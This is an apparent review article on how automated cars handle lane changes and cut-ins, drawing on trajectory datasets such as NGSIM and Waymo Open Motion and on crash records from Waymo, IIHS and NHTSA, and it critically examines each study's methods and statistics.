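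A system that monitors the next lane can start slowing earlier when a car cuts in. On the A31, the approaching car's cruise control was already slowing as the test car drifted towards it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled the benefit in *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios*, using control settings fitted to commercial systems. Until the sensors detect the new car, the follower keeps responding to its original leader and may even accelerate. In the model, responding 0.6 s earlier cut the collision risk by 91 percent in very adverse cases, and responding 2 s earlier was enough to make even aggressive cut-ins safe. These results assume that the follower brakes as hard as its controller allows once it has detected the car. The Interstate 24 cars took 2 to 3 s to reach the line, which leaves time for an early response if the sensors can detect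 a drift of a few centimetres.

Tests in traffic suggest that many cars respond poorly when another vehicle cuts in. The American Automobile Association (AAA) drove five cars with Level 2 systems in heavy traffic. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) lists 533 events in which a system performed poorly. The most common was an inadequate response to a vehicle cutting in, with 199 cases, and the driver had to intervene in 179 of them. These cases occurred on average once every 8.6 miles, or every 24 minutes, which implies an average speed of about 34 km/h. At that speed a late response usually means a bump or a sharp stop. The rate may be quite different on an open motorway.

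Cars that required hands on the wheel averaged one notable event of any kind every 2.3 miles, compared with one every 7.2 miles for hands-free cars. With only five cars tested, the difference could be due to better sensors in the hands-free models rather than the hands-on requirement. AAA (2025) asks manufacturers to improve how their cars respond to cut-ins.

Short gaps also cause problems for cars further back. In the *openACC* experiments, lines of cars on cruise control amplified small changes of speed, so each car braked harder than the one in front, especially at the shortest headway setting. Human drivers, who could see several vehicles ahead, mostly smoothed the changes out. The researchers had planned to test longer headways on the public road, but other drivers kept cutting into the gaps, so they switched the cars to the shortest setting.

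## Recorded traffic: lane changes between human drivers and automated vehicles

The drivers who followed the test cars on Interstate 24 and the A31 were part of the experiment, whereas recordings of ordinary traffic show how unbriefed drivers behave near an automated car. Researchers use these recordings to measure how much room drivers leave when they cut in ahead of an automated car, and how they respond when an automated car moves in ahead of them. Both measurements depend on how accurately the recording locates each vehicle.

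### The datasets and their errors

A trajectory dataset records the position of each vehicle in view, usually ten times a second. Software calculates speed from successive positions, so a 10 cm error in one position changes the speed over that tenth of a second by 1 m/s. Researchers smooth the data to remove these jumps, but smoothing also flattens real events such as sudden braking.

| Dataset | Collected | Where | Automated vehicles | Recorded by |
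|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) | 2005 (I-80 site) | Two motorways and two city streets in the US | None | Cameras beside the road |
| Lyft Level 5 | October 2019 to March 2020 | One 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto | 20 test cars | The cars' own sensors |
| Waymo Open Motion | Before 2021 | Several US cities | Waymo's Level 4 cars | The cars' own sensors |
| Third Generation Simulation | By 2024 | Chicago and Washington, D.C. | One to three test cars per site, Levels 1 to 3 | Helicopter and fixed cameras |

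NGSIM has long been the standard record of how people drive without automated cars around them. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on a 30-storey building filmed about 500 m of the I-80 motorway near San Francisco for a total of 45 minutes on 13 April 2005. Simulations still use NGSIM data. For example, the study of lost radio links described earlier took its traffic from the US-101 site.

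Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, re-tracked the vehicles in part of the I-80 video by hand. They found that neighbouring camera views overlapped slightly, although the original team had treated them as meeting exactly. With a 1 m overlap, for example, a car's recorded position jumps forward by 1 m when it crosses from one view to the next. If smoothing spreads this jump over a second, a car doing 10 m/s appears to speed up to 11 m/s and slow down again. The recorded gap to the car behind is also 1 m too long until that car crosses. Coifman and Li also found 23 percent more vehicles than the original team had.

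An analysis cited in *NGSIM Data Error Analysis and Reconstruction* found physically impossible spacing in 4.0 to 12.4 percent of leader-follower pairs. Coifman and Li (2017) argue in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that cleaning the published data cannot fix these errors.

The Lyft data come from the ride-hailing company's self-driving division, which was called Level 5, a name that does not refer to the cars' level of automation. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes 170,000 scenes of 25 seconds each, in which the cars' software logged the vehicles around them. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) reports that the cars drove only between 8 am and 4 pm. Because they followed a fixed route in the daytime, the data include many passes through the same junctions but little variety.

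Most research on lane changes around automated cars uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 scenes of 20 seconds, about 574 hours. Waymo selected scenes in which road users interact (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021), so the dataset cannot show how often risky lane changes occur in ordinary driving. Waymo's software computed the road users' tracks afterwards, using later frames as well as earlier ones, so the tracks are smoother than what the car's sensors recorded at the time.

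Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, checked the dataset against an independent recording. In January 2023, a helicopter with a high-resolution camera followed driverless taxis through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler. The team timed vehicles by hand at 40 points along a 2.2 km road to measure the recording's error. The error had a standard deviation of about 1.1 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, so the error in a measured gap between two vehicles is about 1.5 m.

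They then compared 13 lane changes by the taxis with 200 from Waymo's dataset, using the gaps and relative speeds over the 6 seconds around the line crossing. After a correction for measurement error, the Phoenix lane changes differed more from Waymo's than Waymo's did from one another (p = 0.0086). In other comparisons, Waymo's data contained too few short headways and too little hard braking, the events that matter most for safety.

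The lane-change result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The test shuffled 22,500 distances between pairs of lane changes as if they were independent, but all the distances between the two datasets involve the same 13 taxi manoeuvres. Zhang, Chung and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of smoothing from the effects of newer software or different streets. The dataset has had no new driving added since its release in 2021, so it may not reflect how Waymo's cars drive now.

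The Third Generation Simulation data were meant to fill the gap left by company datasets by recording how people drive around automated cars. In *Introduction to the Third Generation Simulation Dataset*, Ammourah, Beigi and colleagues (2025) describe using a helicopter to follow Level 2 cars for 2.5 to 3 miles on motorways in Chicago, which gives much longer records than a fixed camera. In Washington they used cameras on overpasses and buildings, matched vehicles between cameras by hand, and filled the stretches that no camera covered by linear interpolation, so a driver who brakes in one of those stretches appears to pass through it at a constant speed.

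The bigger limitation is the small number of automated lane changes. Each site had at most three test cars. For safety, the team at one Chicago site chose an exit that needed no more than three automated lane changes per run. In the Washington data, according to *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026), the Level 2 cars stayed in one lane and the Level 3 cars made only left turns.

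### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used Waymo's data to test whether people cut in closer ahead of an automated car than ahead of a human driver. They kept 25,906 scenes in which the Waymo car drove at 5 m/s or more for at least five seconds. They counted a lane change as a cut-in if the vehicle entered the lane no more than 25 m ahead of the follower, reached a sideways speed of 0.3 m/s, and took between 0.5 and 6 s. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human drivers within 75 m of it.

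| | Waymo car as follower | Human driver as follower |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap at lane entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median speed of the lane-changing vehicle | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the follower | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median time to collision, where defined | 10.2 s | 8.3 s |
| Median slowing by the follower in the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |
| Gap under 5 m ("critical") | 9.1% | 14.4% |
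| Gap of 5 to 10 m ("moderate") | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more ("low") | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The 2 m difference in the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 7.43 to 7.80 m for the Waymo car and 9.14 to 9.99 m for human drivers. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and so works for skewed data, gave a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The effect is small, though. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo car would have the smaller gap about 57 percent of the time.

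Part of the difference could come from speed, because the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car happened on faster roads. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for followers travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, which left 291 and 1,007 cut-ins with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 m. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers that difference in about an eighth of a second.

Time to collision did not differ significantly (p = 0.127), but the test had little chance of detecting a difference. In 91.4 percent of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the lane-changing vehicle was at least as fast as the Waymo car, so time to collision was infinite. Only 61 cases had a finite value. The researchers therefore graded severity by the gap alone.

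Alhuraish and colleagues describe the larger speed advantage as a higher closing speed and take it as a sign that drivers expect the automated car to give way. This seems mistaken, because a vehicle that enters the lane 6.9 km/h faster than its follower is pulling away from it and so needs less room to begin with. At the median speeds, the gap ahead of the Waymo car grows by 1.9 m every second and the gap ahead of a human driver by 1.1 m, so the two gaps would be equal after little more than 2 s.

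In one cut-in that the researchers replay in detail, the danger arose because the Waymo car was faster than the car cutting in. The human driver entered the lane 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo car and then braked. By the end of the lane change, the gap was 5.0 m and the Waymo car was closing at 4.4 m/s, a time to collision of 1.1 s. The Waymo car needed to brake at about 1.9 m/s² and recovered within 3 s. The researchers call this case representative, but the Waymo car was already the faster vehicle at lane entry, which was true in only 8.6 percent of the cut-ins.

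Some of the measurements also look wrong. The median smallest distance ahead of the Waymo car during the lane change is 12.1 m, more than the 7.58 m at lane entry. The paper defines both from bumper to bumper, so the smallest distance cannot exceed the distance at entry. The numbers would make sense if the smallest distance were measured between the vehicles' centres. The median lane change took 0.6 s from crossing into the lane to settling in it, just over the 0.5 s minimum for a cut-in to count. A car on the 5 s path described earlier needs about 3 s for this, so the software may have caught only part of the movement or counted some vehicles that never changed lanes.

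Measurement error could account for part of the 2 m. The Waymo car measures the gap in front of its own bumper at close range. For two other cars 60 m away, its sensors may detect only one end of each vehicle, and the software has to estimate the rest. Alhuraish and colleagues do not report how large these errors are.

Human drivers also cut in much closer on some roads than on others. In the German motorway recordings that Lu and colleagues analysed, 1,219 lane changes had a gap of up to 25 m, and 458 of these (38 percent) had a gap within 10 m. In Waymo's data, the share was 52 percent when the follower was a human driver and 68 percent when it was the Waymo car. The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues measured the gap earlier, when the sideways movement began. Still, the 14-point difference between the two groups of human drivers is almost as large as the 16-point difference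 between the Waymo car and the human drivers around it.

The typical cut-in left the Waymo car a gap of 7.58 m, which is a headway of 0.6 s at its speed of about 45 km/h. By comparison, UNECE Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to leave its follower at least 1 s when it changes lanes automatically. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars allow for at least 2 m less room than data on human followers would suggest. This is sensible advice even if drivers are not taking advantage of automated cars, because the cars still have to deal with the smaller gaps.

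### Who cooperates in a lane change

Chung and Talebpour based their simulations of how cooperation might spread, discussed earlier, on 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's data. They described each lane-changing vehicle by ten measurements, including the duration of the lane change, the peak sideways speed and the speed gained, and each follower by four, based on its acceleration and changes of speed.

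They then used k-means clustering to sort the vehicles into two groups, with each vehicle in the group whose average it was closest to. They labelled one group "cooperative" and the other "defective". Cooperative lane-changers took 4.6 s on average and gained no speed, while defective ones took 3.6 s and gained 1.4 m/s.

By this measure, 69.0 percent of the automated lane-changers were cooperative, compared with 57.9 percent of the human ones. Among followers, 33.1 percent of automated cars and 26.1 percent of human drivers were cooperative.

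A slow, smooth lane change gives the follower more warning, so the figures for lane-changers are easy to interpret. The figures for followers are more ambiguous. Cooperative followers lost 5.0 m/s on average and at some point braked at 3.0 m/s², the most that UNECE lets an automated lane change require of the driver behind. A follower that brakes this hard may be making room, responding to a driver who has forced a way in or, on city streets, approaching a red light. Some of the 33.1 percent could therefore be automated cars reacting to a bad cut-in.

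The next step was to explain the behaviour as a game. From eleven quantities measured before each lane change, such as the gaps and relative speeds, Chung and Talebpour estimated what each outcome was worth to each vehicle. They assumed that drivers usually pick the better option but sometimes don't:

chance of cooperating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ × (value of cooperating − value of defecting)))

When λ is 0, a vehicle chooses at random, and when λ is large, it nearly always takes the better option. The estimated λ was 1.82 for automated vehicles changing lanes and 1.23 for human drivers moving in ahead of other human drivers. At these values, when cooperating is worth one unit more than not cooperating, the automated vehicle cooperates 86 percent of the time and the human driver 77 percent.

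This suggests that automated cars are more predictable, but the evidence is weak. Doubling λ and halving all the values gives exactly the same probabilities, so the data alone cannot distinguish a higher λ from larger values. The model can separate them only because the researchers added a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting.

They used these values to build a payoff table for every lane change and looked for social dilemmas, in which both vehicles would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The reason may be greed, if defecting against a cooperative driver gives the highest payoff, or fear of being the only one to cooperate. About 4 percent of the lane changes were dilemmas for the lane-changer and 11 percent for the follower. Most of these dilemmas involved fear, with or without greed. The model closely matched the total number of cooperative vehicles but was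 only moderately good at predicting individual lane changes.

Chung and Talebpour say that their paper is about a method and that nobody should draw firm conclusions from its results, because Zhang, Chung and colleagues found inaccuracies in the dataset. Talebpour is an author of both papers. Chung and Talebpour also included only completed lane changes, so their data leave out the least cooperative followers, those who closed the gap and made the other driver give up.

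### From near-misses to a crash probability

Neither study estimates how likely a crash is. In *Exploring Discretionary Lane-changing Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles Using the Waymo Open Dataset*, Wen, Huang and colleagues tried to estimate this with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the worst observations and extends it to events worse than any observed. Engineers also use it to estimate floods larger than any on record.

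The researchers watched 28,358 scenes from Waymo's dataset and found 180 discretionary lane changes by Waymo cars and 178 by human drivers, all on surface streets. For each they calculated the gap time, the interval between the moment the lane-changing car should finish and the moment the follower should reach the same place. A gap time of zero or less means a crash. They kept the smallest gap time from each lane change and fitted a curve to these values, which gives:

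crash risk = 1 − exp(−[1 − k × m ÷ s]^(1 ÷ k))

Here m is the typical smallest gap time, s is the spread, and k describes how abruptly the curve ends. If k is zero, the curve has no end, and the expression in the exponent becomes −e^(−m ÷ s).

Suppose that m is 2 s and s is 0.4 s. The table shows how the estimated risk changes with k.

| k | Crash risk per lane change | Crashes expected in 180 lane changes |
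|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 149 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 315 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | None | 0 |

A sample of 180 lane changes without a crash is compatible with every row of the table. The shape of the curve has to be estimated from the near-misses, and a small change in it moves the estimated crash rate from one in 149 lane changes to zero.

Wen and colleagues estimated a crash risk of 1.0 percent for lane changes by Waymo cars (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9 percent) and 2.0 percent for those by human drivers (0.3 to 7.8 percent). They conclude that automation halves the risk. However, the intervals overlap widely, and the data are consistent with either a large advantage for the automated cars or no advantage.

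The absolute crash risks cannot be right, because a person who changes lanes ten times a day at a 2 percent risk would crash every five days on average. Wen and colleagues meant to include only extreme cases, with a gap time below 3 s, but 350 of the 358 lane changes qualified, so the curve mostly describes ordinary driving. The method also assumes that each extreme is the worst of many independent observations. A 5 s lane change recorded ten times a second gives 50 readings, but they are not independent because each is nearly the same as the one before.

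The estimate also depends on which factors the model includes. The published version lets the typical gap time vary with the follower's distance at the start and the difference in speed. Without these two factors, the coefficients for human drivers give a risk of 0.7 percent instead of 2.0. With them, if a lane change starts 10 m ahead of a follower at the same speed, the risk is about 8 percent for a Waymo car and 3 percent for a human. The lower overall risk for Waymo cars would then have to come from bigger gaps or smaller speed differences, as one would hope from a cautious planner. But a risk of 3 to 8 percent at 10 m is implausible, since people often cut in closer than that.

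The study's simpler measurements are more useful. Followers' speeds varied less when a Waymo car changed lanes than when a human driver did, with an average standard deviation of 0.85 m/s against 1.05 m/s (p = 0.046). The follower's speed changed by more than a fifth in 43 percent of the lane changes by Waymo cars and in 50 percent of those by human drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples this small. Variation in acceleration hardly differed. These results suggest that Waymo's lane changes disturbed traffic no more than human ones did, and perhaps slightly less.

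### Whether drivers exploit cautious cars

The smaller gaps that Alhuraish and colleagues measured are consistent with the idea that people cut in closer when they expect a car to brake for them. Some studies have also found that drivers follow automated cars more closely. Ammourah and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people kept a shorter headway behind a car on adaptive cruise control than behind a human driver. Chung and Talebpour cite an analysis of the NGSIM and Lyft data that found a similar result for automated cars in general.

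The same Waymo recordings also contain evidence against exploitation. In Chung and Talebpour's counts, human drivers were cooperative in 61 percent of their lane changes ahead of a Waymo car and in 57 percent of those ahead of another human driver. As followers, they were cooperative 32 percent of the time when a Waymo car moved in and 25 percent when a person did. These differences are too large to be easily explained by chance. The severity figures also include fewer gaps under 5 m ahead of the Waymo car, although a driver who was confident that it would brake could take those too.

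The Waymo car's own following distance may explain both the smaller median gap and the shortage of very small ones. If it always kept 20 m from the car ahead in city traffic, a 4.5 m car moving into the middle of that space would leave 7.75 m behind it, close to the median that Alhuraish and colleagues found. Human followers keep more varied distances, and drivers cut in when a follower leaves a lot of room. The gaps ahead of human drivers would then be larger on average and more varied, as they are in the data, even if nobody treated the automated car differently. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from drivers' intentions.

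Separating them would require data on the gaps that drivers refused as well as those they took, as in the critical-gap methods described earlier. If a driver refused a 7.6 m gap ahead of a human driver and then took one of the same size ahead of a Waymo car, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. The scenes in Waymo's dataset last only 20 seconds, so they rarely show a driver looking for a gap over a long distance.

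Drivers can exploit an automated car only if they recognise it as automated. Waymo's cars have conspicuous sensors, but a production car with a Level 2 system looks like any other. Chung and Talebpour cite a field experiment in which drivers responded differently to an automated car only when they could identify it by sight. In the simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, however, believing that a car was automated made no measurable difference, so drivers may also need experience of how it behaves. Residents of Phoenix or San Francisco have had far more chance to gain that experience since 2021.

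The three studies of lane changes also have the same weaknesses because they all use the same dataset, which covers one company's cars, running software from before 2021, mostly at city speeds. Wen and colleagues left out motorways because they found only 40 lane changes by Waymo cars there. At 45 km/h, a driver who misjudges a gap by 2 m loses less than 0.2 s of headway and usually causes a minor bump at worst. Nobody has yet shown whether drivers take the same risks at 110 km/h, where most Level 2 lane changes happen.

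## Crash records

Researchers can use crash records to check the risk estimates they derive from near-misses. Police records cover human drivers, and since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated systems. Both kinds of record are more reliable about how two vehicles collided than about which one was changing lanes.

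### Human drivers

Waymo's safety data page gives a total of 5.9 million crashes recorded by US police in 2022. The older federal estimate of 240,000 to 610,000 lane-change crashes a year is about 4 to 10 percent of that total.

Newer studies mostly sort crashes by how the vehicles hit each other. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted police-reported crashes off the motorways in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Of the 900,509 vehicles in those crashes between 2021 and 2024, 171,746 (19 percent) were in sideswipes, or one for every 1.3 million miles driven. The share is well above 4 to 10 percent partly because some sideswipes happen without a lane change, when a vehicle drifts over the line or when vehicles going in opposite directions scrape each other.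 Conversely, if a car cuts in and the vehicle behind hits its rear, the crash does not count as a sideswipe.

Lane changes matter more on motorways, which have no cross traffic. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, used 2023 state records for five urban areas. Of the vehicles in police-reported motorway crashes, 20 to 35 percent were in "lateral" crashes with another vehicle, and 45 to 53 percent were in front-to-rear crashes. The lateral share was lower in fatal crashes, at 8 to 21 percent, probably because cars travelling side by side have similar speeds and usually only glance off each other.

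Crash counts based on police reports are too low. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, and crashes that only scrape a door are presumably among the least reported. California does not require police-reported crashes without injuries to be entered in its state database.

### Waymo's crashes by type

Companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo is the only operator of driverless (Level 4) cars that regularly publishes its mileage in enough detail for a comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles on city streets with nobody at the wheel. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The bottom row is calculated from Waymo's overall percentages.

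| Crash type | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, expected | Airbag crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral | 12 | 68 | 3 | 23 |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 34 | 57 |
| Intersection | 15 | 404 | 12 | 241 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 0 | 54 |
| All types | about 183 | about 1,024 | about 80 | about 437 |

Waymo's cars had one lateral injury crash per 23 million miles, against one per 4 million expected from human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. Because Waymo had only 12 such crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent. For airbag crashes, of which there were three, the range for the reduction is 62 to 97 percent. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the human crash rate.

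*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and found 74 percent fewer lateral injury crashes, with an interval from 27 to 94 percent. The newer figure is well within that interval but is not an independent confirmation, because about a fifth of the 271.3 million miles behind it were also counted in the earlier paper.

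Lateral crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes overall, so there is no sign in the record that Waymo's vehicles are unusually good or bad at changing lanes. Lateral crashes made up only 56 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, compared with 389 at intersections.

Waymo's crash record rules out a 1 percent crash risk per lane change, a figure estimated from near-misses. Even if the cars changed lanes only once every ten miles, that risk would have produced about 271,000 crashes.

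### How the comparison works

The expected figures come from state police records and official estimates of how far people drive:

expected crashes = (human-driven vehicles in crashes ÷ miles driven by people) × Waymo's miles

Waymo compares its cars only with passenger vehicles in the same counties, and leaves out motorways. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because the two methods give different rates. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody outside the fleet has had one crash in 100 miles, so counting crashes would make it look twice as dangerous even though it drove no worse. Counting vehicles gives a rate of one per 100 miles in both cases.

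Waymo raises the figure for human drivers, assuming that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the expected number of lateral injury crashes would fall from 68 to about 46, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag figures have no such correction and show a similar reduction, so the result for lateral crashes does not depend on it.

Human crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.0 in Phoenix. Within each city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

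The lateral group excludes front-to-rear, intersection, head-on and backing crashes, so it consists mostly of collisions in which one vehicle moves sideways into another going the same way. It includes crashes that don't involve a lane change, such as those caused by drifting out of a lane or squeezing past a parked van. But it may miss some lane-change crashes, because a crash in which a follower hits the back of a car that has just cut in can be counted in the front-to-rear group.

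The count of 12 crashes does not separate those in which a Waymo moved into someone's path from those in which it stayed in its lane and another driver moved over. Waymo includes every crash regardless of fault and publishes no fault data because it considers fault a legal question. This is reasonable for measuring overall safety, but it makes the figure a poor test of the lane-change software, since a car that never changed lanes would still be sideswiped sometimes.

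The rate is also per mile, not per lane change. If Waymo's cars change lanes half as often as human drivers do, part of the 82 percent difference comes from making fewer lane changes. Passengers benefit either way, but a planner that avoids lane changes on city streets may not be able to avoid them on a slip road.

### Crashes from behind

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, by 48 percent, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the expected ones. In most of them, another vehicle hits the Waymo.

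Teoh and colleagues examined two-vehicle crashes over 50 million miles, separating those in which Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from those in which they were hit. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, compared with about 22 times expected for human drivers. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 13 times, also compared with about 22 expected. Waymo's cars were therefore hit at a 40 percent lower rate, but the confidence interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher, so this difference could be due to chance.

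In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026), Wiacek, of NHTSA, analysed the reports that companies filed between July 2021 and June 2025. Another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind in 256 crashes. The driverless car had already stopped in 78 percent of them, so those crashes can't have resulted from a cut-in. In the other 56 or so, it was slowing or moving more slowly than the vehicle behind. Some of those could have followed a lane change, but the analysis doesn't show how many.

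An automated car can also cause other drivers to rear-end it by braking unexpectedly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how often automated vehicles hit another vehicle with how often they are hit. The ratio is exactly 1 for rear-end crashes between two human drivers, since each crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.12. Abrupt braking would lower this ratio by adding crashes in which the car is hit. But driverless cars were stationary in 52 percent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven vehicles, so Jang found no sign that unusual stopping explains the result. This test is indirect and would miss cars that brake sharply without stopping.

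### Whether a company can assess itself

Waymo's staff wrote the benchmark papers, chose the crash types and run the website. The company replies that the methods have passed peer review and that anyone can repeat the calculations, since it publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash. TechSpot, a technology news site, considered the IIHS study more significant because it came from outside the company.

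Teoh and colleagues used a different method from Waymo. They read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents and removed those that were not crashes, happened on private land or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases without a majority. They judged 22 percent of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, and their rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers.

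The sideswipe rate was 77 percent lower than for human drivers, with an interval from 55 to 88 percent. There were 9 sideswipes, and human drivers would have had about 39. The reduction is close to Waymo's own figure for lateral crashes, which came from a method with quite different weaknesses.

The main weakness of the IIHS method is that the researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to involve the police. They dismissed 147 of 167 sideswipes by all companies' Level 4 cars as too minor, and a stricter reader might have kept more. When they checked the reports of all types of crashes they had dismissed, they found signs of police involvement in 16 percent. The same rate among sideswipes would add about 24, spread over every company and including cars with safety drivers. The gap for Waymo's driverless cars alone is 30, so their advantage would shrink but not disappear.

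Streetsblog USA (2026) reported that Waymo's overall rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and suggested that this gap may reflect how police in each city report crashes more than how the cars drive.

The study's judgements are independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and the operators' own crash reports. Two of the three researchers had worked with Waymo's staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. Operators' reports are not always complete. In 2024 NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, because Cruise had failed to report fully how one of its cars injured a pedestrian. Waymo argues that unreported injury crashes are very unlikely in its fleet, since NHTSA can investigate and the cars record everything around them.

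Operators have less influence over insurance claims, because other people file them and adjusters decide who pays. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles. Waymo faced 9 successful or pending claims for property damage and 2 for injury, while human drivers would have been expected to face 78 and 26. The claims are good evidence of who was responsible, which the crash counts don't show, but they don't separate lane changes from other driving.

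Another common objection is that about half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. It can't explain the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. People also commonly object that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that this is how people really drive. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that beating the average does not make a car "safe".

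### Lane changes in the federal reports

NHTSA's analysis comes closest to isolating lane changes. Wiacek's team classified 1,437 crashes of light vehicles, and 303 of them (21 percent) were side or angle collisions between vehicles going the same way. In 94 percent of these, the other vehicle hit the automated one. The table shows what the automated vehicle was doing in those crashes.

| Movement before the crash | No safety driver | Safety driver, system engaged |
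|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 43% | 24% |
| Picking up passengers | 24% | 0% |
| Going straight | 18% | 48% |
| Parked | 10% | 0% |
| Changing lanes | 3% | 10% |
| Turning right | 1% | 7% |
| Other | 3% | 10% |

Four years of reports include about seven driverless cars and three supervised ones that were hit while changing lanes. Many of the reports describe minor contact. In a typical sideswipe involving a driverless car, a person misjudges the space beside a stationary vehicle.

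The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 18 of the 303 crashes. Eight of those 18 happened after a safety driver had deliberately taken over, although only 24 of the 303 crashes followed such a takeover. Drivers take over when something is already going wrong, so this doesn't show that intervening made things worse. It does fit the simulator evidence that a person who takes back control mid-manoeuvre often can't recover.

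Jang used a language model to sort 2,450 incidents from all operators into the categories of the national police sample, then compared the mix of crash types with that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

In Jang's first count, same-direction sideswipes appeared 2.2 times as common among the serious crashes of driverless cars as among those of human drivers. The ratio was high because of towing. Jang classed a crash as serious if someone was hurt, an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed, and operators tow their cars for reasons that have little to do with damage, such as a misaligned sensor. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted only tows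 of the other vehicle, the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34. The lower ratio is probably more accurate, but the result is uncertain because it reverses depending on which tows are counted, and Jang does not list sideswipes among the differences that held up in every test.

A more reliable finding is that the driverless car was stationary in 65 percent of these sideswipes, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. A stationary car isn't changing lanes, so the lane-change software could have directly contributed to at most about a third of them.

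All of these studies depend on the operators' written accounts. Jang found 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the written accounts. NHTSA's analysts also had the coded damage, but their 94 percent figure could still be somewhat too high.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz (2026) of the University of California used language models to search the same reports for "edge cases", the crashes least like the others. More often than other crashes, these involved pedestrians or cyclists, strange behaviour by the other road user, odd road layouts, or a system that had disengaged. The method is useful for choosing test scenarios, but it sorts crashes by how unusual they are, so an ordinary bad merge would not stand out.

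### Three cases

Understanding AI reviewed the 38 Waymo reports from July 2024 to February 2025 that involved an injury or an airbag. In one case, according to Waymo, its car slowed behind a stopped truck and moved slightly to the left within its lane, preparing to change lanes. The driver of an SUV in the next lane jerked the wheel to the left and ran into the opposite kerb. Waymo says its car did not leave its lane or touch the SUV.

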